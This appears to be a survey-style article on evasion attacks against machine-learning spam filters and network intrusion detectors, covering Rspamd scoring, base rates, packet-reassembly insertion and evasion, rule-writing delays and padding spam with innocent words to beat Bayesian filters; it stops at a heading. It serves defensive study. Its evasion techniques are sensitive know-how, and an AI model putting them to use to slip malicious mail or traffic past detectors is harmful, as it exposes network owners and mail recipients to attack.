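# Evasion attacks on machine-learning spam filters and intrusion detectors, and how to build resistance in before deployment

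## How learned filters and detectors decide, and what an evasion attack is

A spam filter separates malicious email from harmless email, and a network intrusion detection system (NIDS) looks for break-ins and other attacks in the traffic that crosses a network. Many of these detectors now use machine learning as well as rules written by engineers. They score each input using patterns learned from past examples. Spammers rewrite messages that get blocked, and intruders can reshape their traffic to resemble ordinary use. An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that a trained detector labels it harmless, without changing the detector itself. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on such attacks to 2004, when studies of spam filters showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could fool a simple classifier and leave the message readable.

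### From message to action

Rspamd is a spam filter that runs alongside a mail server. Its documentation traces one example message from arrival to the filter's decision. The message names a company's chief executive as its sender and advertises cheap pills in capital letters.

An email reaches the server as one block of text, which Rspamd first parses into headers, text, web links and attachments. Rspamd also receives delivery details, such as the network address of the sending machine. It then extracts features, which are measured properties of the input. Some checks compare the sending machine with those the domain's owner has authorised. Others look up addresses and links on public blocklists. A statistical classifier compares the words with those of earlier spam and legitimate mail, and here it returns a 95% probability of spam. Each finding has a weight, and Rspamd adds the weights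 to get a score.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Domain owner has not authorised the sending machine | 1.00 |
| Domain owner asks receivers to reject such mail | 2.00 |
| Subject line in capitals | 1.50 |
| Sending address on a blocklist | 2.00 |
| Link to a domain on a blocklist | 5.00 |
| Statistical classifier, 95% spam | 3.38 |
| Total | 14.88 |

Rspamd then compares the score with a set of thresholds. By default, it can delay a message that scores 4 or more, marks it as spam at 6 or more, and refuses it at 15 or more. Mail programs usually file marked messages in the spam folder. The pills advertisement scores 14.88, so it goes to the spam folder, 0.12 points short of refusal.

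The learned classifier supplied less than a quarter of that total. If the spammer reworded the text so that the classifier added nothing, the message would still score 11.50 and land in the same folder. So an evasion rate measured against a classifier alone can overstate how much spam reaches an inbox. But a sender with a fresh domain and a clean server avoids most of the other points, and then the wording may determine whether the message reaches the inbox.

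A network connection goes through the same steps, but the features can look very different. Zeek, a program that logs network traffic, records one domain name lookup as a connection that lasted 0.067 seconds, during which the machine that opened it sent 62 bytes. Other fields record how many bytes came back and the state in which the connection ended. A classifier trained on these records receives a row of numbers and never the content of the traffic.

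SnortML, the machine-learning part of the intrusion detector Snort, reads the content of web requests. According to Snort (2024), one component parses a request and passes the query at the end of the address to a classifier. It can also pass along the data that the request submits. The classifier returns the probability that this text contains an exploit, meaning input that abuses a flaw in software. SnortML can raise an alert based on that probability, and the operator can configure it to block the traffic.

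### Why a lower threshold is not free

The scores of harmless and malicious inputs overlap. A legitimate newsletter full of capitals and links can score higher than a carefully written scam, so any threshold an operator sets will misclassify some inputs. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs.

Suppose that 100 malicious inputs arrive among 10,000 harmless ones. With a high threshold, a detector catches 70 of the attacks and wrongly flags 10 harmless inputs. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags, is 0.1%, and seven of every eight alarms are real. If the operator lowers the threshold, the detector catches 99 attacks but flags 100 harmless inputs, a false positive rate of 1%. The 29 extra catches come with 90 extra false alarms, and about half of all alarms are now wrong. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*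 (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) uses the figures from this second setting to show how a detector can appear excellent but be impractical to use.

The rarer the attacks, the worse this gets. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Only 20 records in a million are then malicious. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

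P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(not I)·P(A|not I)]

With P(I) = 0.00002, even a detector that misses nothing needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at that same rate, the share is 58%. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. The detection rate has little effect on these shares because the second term dominates the denominator. The same arithmetic applies to any rare attack, but the figures do not carry over to every mail filter, because Axelsson assumed the inputs for an imaginary site and bulk spam is far more common than intrusions were there.

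Operators therefore treat the threshold as a compromise. Rspamd's *Configuration fundamentals* advises them to raise the rejection threshold when legitimate mail bounces and to lower it when obvious spam is only marked. Arp and colleagues also warn that a threshold tuned on test data in a laboratory may behave quite differently on the varied traffic of a real network. These limits help the attacker, who only needs to get a score below a threshold that the defender cannot freely lower.

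### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

A signature is a hand-written pattern that marks an input as malicious when it matches. Signatures produce few false positives for well-defined attacks. According to *SnortML*, a guide from Cisco, the company behind Snort, a signature can also cover variations of an exploit, depending on the rule and the traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) therefore slightly overstate the main weakness of signatures in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* when they say that signatures cannot catch new attacks.

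A supervised classifier learns from examples of both classes. SnortML's attack examples include SQL injections, which smuggle database commands into a web request, and its benign examples include legitimate database queries. Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* says the network can generalise, recognising a new exploit that resembles those in its training data. But Arp and colleagues point out that if most attacks in the training data come from one region of the network, the model may learn to recognise that range of addresses instead of anything about the attacks themselves.

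An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. It can flag unknown attacks because it needs no examples of attacks to learn from, but the boundary of "normal" is hard to draw and false positives can be frequent. Papers on intrusion detection, including elShehaby and Matrawy's, often treat all machine learning as anomaly detection. But classifiers and anomaly detectors call for different evasion strategies. An attacker tries to look unlike past attacks to evade a classifier, but must look like the site's own normal traffic to evade an anomaly detector.

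### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion happens after training, whereas in poisoning the attacker corrupts the data or labels from which the detector learns, so that the trained detector is faulty. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses influence to distinguish "causative" attacks, which alter the training process, from "exploratory" attacks, which leave it alone but may probe the detector or send it crafted inputs. A spammer can evade a filter by disguising the telltale words of an advertisement, or poison it by sending messages full of ordinary words so that it learns to associate those words with spam. The aim of such poisoning may be to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off.

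Retraining blurs the boundary between evading a filter and corrupting its training data. Rspamd can feed messages back to its statistical classifier as new examples, with labels that depend on its own verdicts. A spam message that scores low enough could therefore evade the filter and also train it to treat similar messages as legitimate.

### What the attacker knows and what comes back

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm, and the parameters that training produced. An attacker with perfect knowledge ("white-box") has all four. Few real attackers do, but assuming it lets defenders test against the worst case. An attacker with limited knowledge ("grey-box") typically knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the data or the parameters. Such an attacker usually collects similar data, trains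 a substitute called a surrogate model, and plans the attack on it. The attacker then relies on transferability, which means that inputs that fool one model often fool another, when using the attack on the real target.

Even in a zero-knowledge ("black-box") attack, the attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks a spam filter knows that it judges email and can guess roughly what its training data contained. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes affect the detector. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that watches programs run, where adding code that never executes has no effect. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attack should not be called black-box if the attacker knows the target's features. By that standard, much published work on intrusion detectors would not count as black-box.

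Attacks also differ in the feedback the attacker gets. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguish score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees the detector's numerical output, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the label. Scores help the attacker more, because a small change in the input produces a small change in the score, from which the attacker can tell which direction helps. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, class score-based attacks as grey-box, while NIST classes them as black-box. An attacker with no feedback can still try blind changes or rely on a surrogate.

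Email senders get a little feedback from the filter. When Rspamd refuses a message, the sending server receives an error at once, but a message bound for the spam folder is accepted in the same way as one bound for the inbox. A spammer can learn more by having an account on the target service and checking where messages arrive. An intrusion detector sends its alerts to the defenders, so elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that outsiders can query one, though they leave open the possibility of side channels, or indirect signs of its decisions. A detector that blocks traffic might provide one, since the attacker may notice that a connection has failed.

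### Feature space and problem space

A model receives only numbers computed from the email or packets. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formal account. Real objects z make up the problem space. A feature mapping φ turns each object into a vector φ(z) of n numbers, and these vectors make up the feature space. If s is the score and t the threshold, the detector flags z when s(φ(z)) ≥ t. To evade it, the attacker needs a transformation T such that s(φ(T(z))) < t and T(z) still does its malicious work.

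For a filter that records only which words occur in an email, removing the word "pills" in feature space means changing a 1 to a 0. In problem space, somebody has to write an advertisement that sells pills without using the word. elShehaby and Matrawy give a network example in which one feature of a connection is the length of its longest packet. In feature space, an attacker would enter a larger number, but an outsider has no access to the vector. The outsider must enlarge a real packet and send it, which also raises the total number of bytes and the average packet length. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features, and these changes may raise or lower the score.

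Turning numbers back into objects is the hard part. Many different emails share one list of words, and some lists of numbers correspond to no possible connection. An attacker who has computed the ideal vector may therefore find that no input produces it, and have to search real modifications for one that comes close. Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions on the search: the attacker must be able to make the change, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the change must survive any cleaning before the model runs. Rosenberg and colleagues contrast this with images, where an attacker can recolour any pixel and still have a valid picture. A success rate in feature space is therefore evidence about the model but only weak evidence about what an attacker could send.

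### The detector supply chain

Attackers can also reach a detector through what its makers build it from. The detector supply chain runs roughly in this order:

1. **Data collection.** The developer gathers mail or traffic, which may represent the customer's network poorly. Arp and colleagues found at least some sampling bias in 90% of the 30 security papers they reviewed.
2. **Labelling.** Somebody or something marks each example as malicious or harmless. Reliable labels for network attacks are scarce, and developers often borrow verdicts from outside services that do not always agree.
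3. **Threat feeds.** Other organisations supply lists of bad addresses, domains and message fingerprints. By default, a match with Rspamd's public fingerprint blocklist adds 12 points, enough on its own to send a message to the spam folder.
4. **Feature extractors.** Parsers and other code turn inputs into numbers. If they read an input differently from the recipient's software, malicious content can hide in the gap.
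5. **Training.** The developer fits the model, sometimes on top of a pre-trained one from another supplier. Vassilev and colleagues list suppliers who add malicious code to a model among the routes for poisoning.
6. **Testing and thresholds.** The developer measures errors on data held back from training and sets the default thresholds.
7. **Updates.** The finished model travels to customers. Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, trains the SnortML models, and Cisco ships them in the same kind of package that carries other Snort updates.

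Post-deployment filtering begins where this chain ends and covers whatever defenders add around a detector already in service to stop bad inputs as they arrive, such as a new signature after an attack, a blocklist entry after complaints, or an extra check in front of the model. Biggio and Roli call the wider pattern reactive security and object that it cannot prevent an attack nobody has seen before. They propose instead that designers simulate attacks on their own system, fix what fails and repeat the process before release. In practice the two approaches overlap, because a model update trained on last month's attacks is also a reaction, even though it reaches the customer through the supply chain.

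## Hand-written rules and why attackers outpaced them

The oldest way to stop attacks is to study past ones and write rules that describe them. Most spam filters and intrusion detectors of the 1990s worked this way, and many detectors still do.

### Keywords, blocklists and signatures

A keyword rule searches an email for words that are common in spam, such as "free" or "congratulations". Friends use these words too, so one match is weak evidence, and filters began adding up many weak signs, as Rspamd still does. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, checked each message against hundreds of hand-written patterns, according to a history of spam filtering on 150sec.

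A blocklist filters messages by the sending machine or the links they contain, not by their wording, so it sometimes blocks senders who aren't spammers. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) describes a badly configured mail server that sends "undeliverable" notices to people whose addresses a spammer has forged. Those notices are also unsolicited bulk mail, so the server can be blocklisted even though its owner never advertised anything.

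Network signatures have a more formal structure, which *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) describes for the detectors Snort and Suricata. The first part of a rule gives the action to take on a match, such as raising an alert, and the addresses, ports and protocol the rule applies to. The second part gives the content to match and notes for the analyst. In the 1990s that content was usually a short fixed string. One well-known signature matched any request to a web server that contained "phf", the name of a web-server script that intruders could abuse.

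A search for exact text fails as soon as that text changes. Bhowmick and Hazarika describe spammers who put hyphens between the letters of "free", or split the word with an HTML comment, which mail programs do not display. The recipient still sees "free", but the filter doesn't find it. Later, spammers moved their text into images. Filter developers responded with software that reads text in images and with signatures of known spam images, and spammers then altered each copy slightly. By mid-2012, one filter's database held more than 40 million spam signatures.

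### One stream of packets, two readings

Intruders could also leave the forbidden string unchanged and change how they sent it. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) showed in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that a NIDS and the computer it protects can interpret the same packets differently.

Computers send data across a network in numbered pieces, and the receiver puts the pieces back in order. A NIDS usually works from a copy of the traffic. To search for "phf", it has to reassemble the pieces itself, and it can only predict what the receiving computer will end up with.

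Suppose an attacker sends the letters p, h, X and f in four packets, and makes the packet with the X faulty so that the web server discards it. A NIDS that accepts the faulty packet reads "phXf" and raises no alert, while the server reads "phf". Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. They reserved "evasion" for the reverse case, in which the NIDS discards a packet that the server accepts. If the NIDS drops the h, for example, it reads "pf". Making the NIDS stricter about faulty packets prevents some insertions but makes evasions possible, and making it more lenient does the opposite.

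Some of these mismatches were bugs that programmers could easily fix. For example, every packet carries a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage, and a NIDS that skips this check will accept packets that the server rejects. Other mismatches are harder to fix because the packet doesn't contain all the information the NIDS needs. A packet also carries a limit on how many routers may forward it, and an attacker can set the limit so that the packet reaches the NIDS but expires before the server. To detect this, the NIDS would need a map of the network.

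Overlapping pieces cause the same kind of trouble. Two pieces can cover the same position in the stream with different data, and the receiver's operating system determines which data is kept. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux kept the newer data in some arrangements. Without information about which system the receiving computer runs, a NIDS cannot determine what that computer read.

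Ptacek and Newsham tried this on four popular products. They sent the "phf" request to a real machine in 27 ways, noted whether each product reported an attack, and compared that with what the machine had received. None of the four detected the request when it was split into IP fragments, which are normal in internet traffic. One product, RealSecure, also accepted packets with bad checksums. SessionWall-3 rejected those, but lost track of a connection when the testers added fake connection-opening packets that the target ignored.

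The tests were uneven because one product was a beta version of a general network monitor and the testers could run only part of the suite on another. The results are therefore weak evidence of which product was best. The argument about missing information doesn't depend on them, and it has held up well.

Developers responded by having a NIDS raise an alert whenever pieces overlap, or by letting its operator tell it which reassembly policy each protected computer follows. Snort and Suricata offer the second option, using descriptions of operating systems that researchers published in 2005 and 2007. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) checked those policies against current systems. Windows and Linux had since changed how they reassemble IPv4 traffic, and Snort, Suricata and Zeek all still reassembled data differently from the tested systems in some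 cases.

Updating the descriptions would not be enough, because they cover only pairs of overlapping pieces. In a second study, *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data*, Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025) tested every possible arrangement of three pieces. They then tried to work out how each of 61 protocol implementations handles three pieces from how it handles two, and succeeded for only 25.

To exploit this, an attacker must identify the target's operating system and forge packets carefully, and the malicious content must travel unencrypted, which rules out much modern traffic. Conflicting overlaps are also rare in ordinary use, so an alert on them is a reasonable warning. Ptacek and Newsham made that point in 1998, and added that the operator would learn from such an alert that something is wrong, but not what. More signatures would not have helped, because the rule for "phf" was correct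 and the fault was in the code that prepared the text for it.

### Why a variant costs less than a rule

An attacker needs only one variant that passes, while the rule writer has to guess which variants will come next. A broader rule catches more versions of an attack but causes more false alarms, the same trade-off an operator faces when setting a threshold. Vermeer and colleagues interviewed seven people who wrote or managed rules at a security company. One said the company keeps old rules even if the new version of a malicious tool no longer triggers them, because somebody may still use the old version.

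Attackers can also test their attacks in advance. Spammers can do this with an account on the target service, which Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, call an "inside account". Ptacek and Newsham reported that once they had written their scripts, they could test a new intrusion detector "in a matter of minutes". But one of the four products came only with its own hardware, at a price they could not justify, so they had to borrow access from a customer. Attackers don't face that obstacle with Snort, Suricata or Zeek, which anyone can download.

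Each further attempt costs little. In phishing, where a fake website collects passwords, criminals can buy ready-made kits that need no technical knowledge. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) notes that some kits include tools for breaking into somebody else's web server, so the attacker does not pay for hosting.

Defenders are slower, and much of the delay is deliberate. Somebody has to notice the attack, write a rule, test it on harmless traffic and send it out. An analyst told Vermeer and colleagues that a new rule should run in testing for a day or two, and preferably a week. Among the company's own rules that went through testing and later led to an investigation, the median time in testing was 11 days. The company deleted 26% of the rules in testing before they reached live use. The interviewees were cautious because they feared a flood of false alarms more than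 almost anything else. Such a flood overwhelms analysts and can crash the underlying database.

Some invented times show how these delays interact. Suppose that a spammer sends an advertisement at a steady rate. The defender needs four hours to notice it, one to write a rule, six to test the rule on legitimate mail and one to distribute it, so the defender's delay D is 12 hours. The spammer then sees that messages no longer reach a test account and starts trying new wordings, at ten minutes each. One wording in five passes, so a replacement takes five tries on average, and the spammer's delay A is 50 minutes. If each rule stops only the variant it was written for, the share of the time during which spam gets through is:

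D / (D + A)

| Case | D | A | Share of time spam gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 h | 50 min | 94% |
| Defender works six times faster | 2 h | 50 min | 71% |
| Broader rules, so that one wording in 100 passes | 12 h | 16 h 40 min | 42% |
| Same broader rules, but each try takes one minute | 12 h | 1 h 40 min | 88% |

In this example, broader rules help the defender more than a much faster response does. But the gain depends on each attempt taking the attacker some effort, and it mostly disappears once a script makes the attempts. The formula also understates the spammer's success, because it assumes that the spammer waits until a rule arrives before preparing the next variant. A spammer who starts on the next variant straight away has it ready in time in every row except the third, so spam gets through without a break. In the third row, the share still rises from 42%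 to 72%.

### Measured delays

Oest and colleagues compared when people visited phishing pages with when those pages appeared on lists of known phishing sites. Fake pages often load images from the genuine company's website or send the victim there afterwards, and each such request leaves a time-stamped record in the company's logs. The researchers collected these records at one large financial company from October 2018 to September 2019.

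The average attack lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last. The page appeared on a list about nine hours after the first victim arrived, and by then about 63% of the victims had visited. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect, which left roughly five hours at full strength, although attacks were already less than half as effective two hours after detection.

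So blocklists took effect during the average attack, but late. The figures cover one brand, and only the fake pages that contacted its servers, which made up about 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at it. They also describe the lists and browsers of 2018 and 2019, so today's delay may differ.

The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, and some of these lasted for months, which averages don't show. The biggest stayed up for 259 days on a single hacked domain and drew more than 145,000 recorded visits from the company's customers. Such a long stay on one domain does not fit the picture of an attacker who keeps changing faster than the defender can write rules. Many phishing sites use cloaking, which shows an error or a harmless page to the automated visitors that security companies send. In the worked example, cloaking leaves A unchanged and lengthens D, because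 the defender has trouble noticing the attack. The 259-day campaign was not completely concealed, but it continued even though the lists picked up 41 of its web addresses.

The best evidence on network signatures comes from Vermeer and colleagues, who studied about 130,000 rules that a security company used to monitor hundreds of customers' networks. The rules came from two commercial suppliers and the company's own staff, and the records ran from 2008 to 2021. The rulesets kept growing, with only occasional purges. Rule writers changed what a rule detects in about 23% of cases and left most of the others as they were. The researchers sampled 50 changes from each of the two rulesets of one supplier, Emerging Threats, and every change added new threat intelligence, such as a malicious domain that had moved.

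Repairs were slow even when analysts knew that a rule was faulty. The median time to a rule's next update was 13 days after an investigation found a false alarm, and over 30 days after most other kinds of incident.

Rules also seem to lose their value quickly. The company's newest rules led to the most investigations per week, and the number dropped within several weeks. This could be because attackers moved on to something else or because customers fixed the flaw that the attack relied on, and the data can't distinguish the two. Vermeer and colleagues found that maintenance is slow and that most effort goes into new rules, but they didn't measure the time between a new attack and the first rule for it, which is the delay that the speed argument is about.

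The same goes for a bolder claim in the history on 150sec, that spammers defeated SpamAssassin's rules "within days". This may well be true of particular rules, but the article gives no source.

### Where rules keep up

Signatures are still in use despite many predictions that they would disappear. Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues write in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) that many security operations centres, the teams that monitor networks for attacks, "still heavily rely" on them. This is partly because a disguise can be easier to recognise than what it hides. Wittel and Wu consider this a major advantage for filter developers, since most of the traces that evasion tricks leave in a message appear only in spam. Legitimate messages, for example, hardly ever contain an invisible comment in the middle of the word "free". Once an engineer has seen this trick, one rule can catch it in any word, so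 the spammer has to abandon the method rather than just change a spelling.

The number of different filters an attacker faces also matters, because a variant that passes one may fail at the next. Wittel and Wu expected attacks to be easier where a whole organisation shares a single configuration. The security company's own rules may have benefited from a similar effect. They made up 3% of all its rules but featured in 27% of the real incidents. On average, 74% of the incidents involving one of these rules were real, compared with 68% and 65% for the two commercial suppliers. Vermeer and colleagues attribute this to how well the rules fit the company's customers. Secrecy may also have helped, because an attacker can subscribe to a commercial ruleset and test attacks against it, but cannot do the same with rules that a company keeps private.

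Replacing rules with a learned detector does not remove the delay. A classifier that generalises well gives the defender the same advantage as the broader rules in the worked example. But when an attack gets past it, somebody must still notice, label examples, retrain the model and check it for false positives. Dalvi and colleagues complained in 2004 that engineers had to keep rebuilding classifiers by hand as their opponents adapted. For an attack with one distinctive trait, a rule will often be ready first, because an engineer can write it from a single message, whereas a statistical filter may need many labelled copies before it classifies them differently.

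## Adding legitimate-looking words to beat statistical spam filters, 2002–2008

In the early 2000s many filter developers stopped writing rules about spam and began counting words instead. Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) inspired some of these filters. Graham, a programmer, had spent six months writing software that looked for individual signs of spam. One easy rule, flagging any message that contained the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent were hard to catch, and stricter rules meant more false positives. So he wrote a program that learned from his own mail which words distinguished spam from legitimate messages.

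Two papers had applied Bayesian filtering to spam in 1998, but the better of the two filters caught only 92% of spam, with a false positive rate of 1.16%. On his own mail, Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and at first flagged nothing legitimate, though by 2003 he had found five false positives among about 7,740 legitimate messages. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003), he attributed the difference between the two filters partly to his larger collection of examples and partly to his use of message headers, which the earlier filter had ignored.

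### A list of weights and a threshold

Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each word, his program compared how often it occurred in the two collections. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (Graham, 2002) he gives the example of "cash", which occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones. Its spam probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. When a new message arrives, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

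P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

Graham treated a message as spam if P was above 0.9.

This method is a form of naive Bayes. It applies Bayes' theorem, and it is "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence, although words such as "mortgage" and "rate" tend to occur together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For a message that contains the words w₁ to wₙ, the general form is:

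log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legitimate)]

The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall and is the same for every message. Graham left it out because the proportion of spam in his mail changed from hour to hour. Each of the other terms depends on a single word, so a trained filter is just a list of words with a weight for each, plus a threshold. Words more common in spam have positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words it finds, so innocent words lower the total even if they have nothing to do with the rest of the message.

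To see how a spammer can use this, suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and blocks any message with a spam probability above 90%. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, so the log-odds threshold is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.20.

| Word | Spam messages with the word | Legitimate messages with the word | Weight | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
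| pills | 200 | 4 | 3.91 | 4.22 |
| cheap | 120 | 12 | 2.30 | 2.81 |
| order | 120 | 40 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| meeting | 10 | 100 | −2.30 | 0.00 |
| attached | 15 | 90 | −1.79 | 0.15 |
| thanks | 50 | 200 | −1.39 | −0.38 |
| Total | | | 1.83 | 8.41 |

An advertisement with the words "pills", "cheap" and "order" scores 7.31, and the filter blocks it. The spammer then leaves the sales pitch unchanged but adds "meeting", "attached" and "thanks" at the bottom. These words lower the score by 5.48 to 1.83. That still corresponds to an 86% probability of spam, but it is below the cutoff, so the message passes.

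Now suppose that recipients report 100 copies of the padded message and the filter retrains. "Meeting" now occurs in 110 of 1,100 spam messages and 100 of 1,000 legitimate ones, which is 10% of each, so its weight falls to zero. The three added words together now lower the message's score by only 0.23, to 8.41. That is higher than the original advertisement's score, because the reported copies also made "pills", "cheap" and "order" stronger evidence of spam.

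After retraining, though, the filter is more likely to send real messages about meetings to the spam folder, as it would be after a poisoning attack.

### Whose innocent words?

Graham had already seen this happen by accident when a spam message got through his filter because it contained "perl", "python", "scripting" and "morris". Those words looked innocent to his filter because he wrote software and had a friend called Morris. He found this encouraging, since almost anyone else's filter would probably have caught the message. He argued that spammers could not add innocent words on purpose because the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and terms from their work, which a spammer has no way of finding out.

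Graham was also confident because his filter used only the fifteen most telling words in an email, so no number of neutral words could outweigh "viagra". A filter that counted every word would be easy to fool with a big block of random text. He added that if everybody's filter was different, a spammer would have to send a test mailing for each adjustment instead of trying it on a copy of the filter at home.

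A year after his first article, Graham reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that spammers were padding their messages with dictionary words and passages from books. His filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam. The padding had little effect because it resembled neither spam nor his legitimate mail. Disguised spellings also made spam easier to catch, since his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. Graham thought that only rewriting the whole message in less spammy language was likely to work, and that no software short of AI could do that for the spammer.

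John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, tested the claim that nobody could find out a user's innocent words. He presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004 and described them again in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then added feedback by putting a web bug in each message. A web bug is a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches when it displays the message, so the sender can tell that the message arrived. He used these signals to train a second Bayesian filter on the random words in each message. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past the first filter.

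Sending 10,000 messages to get spam to one person isn't worthwhile, but Wittel and Wu noted that the effort might be worthwhile against a large group with a shared filter. The method also fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images. In an online discussion of his experiment, *spam classification breaker* (2004), Graham-Cumming described an easier way to find the words. He looked at the uncommon words that appeared near his email address on public pages, and about 40% of them were "pure ham" ("ham" is filter writers' term for legitimate mail). This was less effective than the method with feedback, but he considered it practical, and the programs that spammers used to collect addresses already visited those pages.

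Wittel and Wu tried an attack that needed no knowledge of the recipient. They took a very short advertisement for a spyware remover and added between 10 and 400 random words, making 1,000 versions at each length. They made one set with words from a dictionary and another with words from a list of common English words, then tested both on two filters trained on 3,000 spam messages and 3,000 legitimate ones. CRM114, which uses sequences of words as well as single words, caught every version. SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, ham (legitimate mail) and unsure. With 100 common words added, it labelled 943 of the 1,000 messages ham and the rest unsure. With 100 dictionary words it labelled none of them ham, and even with 400 it labelled 858 ham.

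Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little. With 100 common words, 735 messages still passed as ham, and with 200 they all did. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words had been enough to get past SpamBayes, but with 50 the filter classified 984 messages as unsure and none as ham. He also mentioned a more serious criticism, that the test messages had almost no headers, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. The experiment used only one advertisement and two filters, so it showed that common words could work but not how often they would.

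### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) asked what a filter should do if its designer expects the spammer to respond. They described a game between the filter and the spammer. The filter gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message it lets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocks. The framework also allows a penalty for measuring a feature, which is close to zero for email. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that passes and loses points for every change to it, because changes take effort or weaken the sales pitch.

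The spammer's best reply to an ordinary naive Bayes filter is the cheapest set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold:

minimise Σ costᵢ, subject to Σ gainᵢ ≥ gap

Here the gap is how far the message scores above the threshold, and each gain is how much one change lowers the score. If even the cheapest set costs more than the message would earn, the spammer leaves the message alone. Finding the cheapest set is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general, but rounding the weights makes it manageable. If every added word costs the same, the spammer adds the most innocent words first. In the pills example, the gap is about 5.1. No two of the three innocent words lower the score by that much, so the spammer needs all three.

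Dalvi and colleagues then worked out the filter's best response to this spammer. An ordinary filter estimates how likely a spammer is to write a given message x′. The adjusted filter estimates how likely a spammer is to send x′ after disguising something else:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every message x that the spammer would turn into x′

In practice, the adjusted filter looks for messages that pass only narrowly. The padded advertisement scores 1.83, and removing any one of the three added words would raise its score back above 2.20. A spammer who adds only as many words as needed would produce a message like this, so the filter counts the probability of the original advertisement as evidence that the padded one is spam.

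The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. These are the results with the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail:

| Spammer's options | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

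Adding 20 words made the ordinary filter useless, and the adjustment completely reversed the damage. When the spammer added words, the adjusted filter also blocked no legitimate messages, compared with two for the ordinary filter.

These results assume that the spammer knows every weight in the original filter but not that the filter has changed, and that the filter's designer knows how difficult each change to a message is for the spammer. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that such knowledge is unlikely in practice, though they thought that both sides could make rough guesses. Even if the guesses are good, the adjusted filter is fragile. It detects disguised spam by how narrowly a message passes the original filter, so it misses a message with one more strong innocent word than necessary. The formula also gives a spam probability of zero to an undisguised advertisement that would have been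 easy to disguise, because the ideal spammer would never send it, although real spammers send many.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for several rounds, with the filter relearning its weights each time. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. As the spammer's favourite words became common in spam, the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer stopped using them. The filter then learned to treat them as legitimate again, and two rounds later the spammer was back to using them.

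### Half a million Hotmail messages

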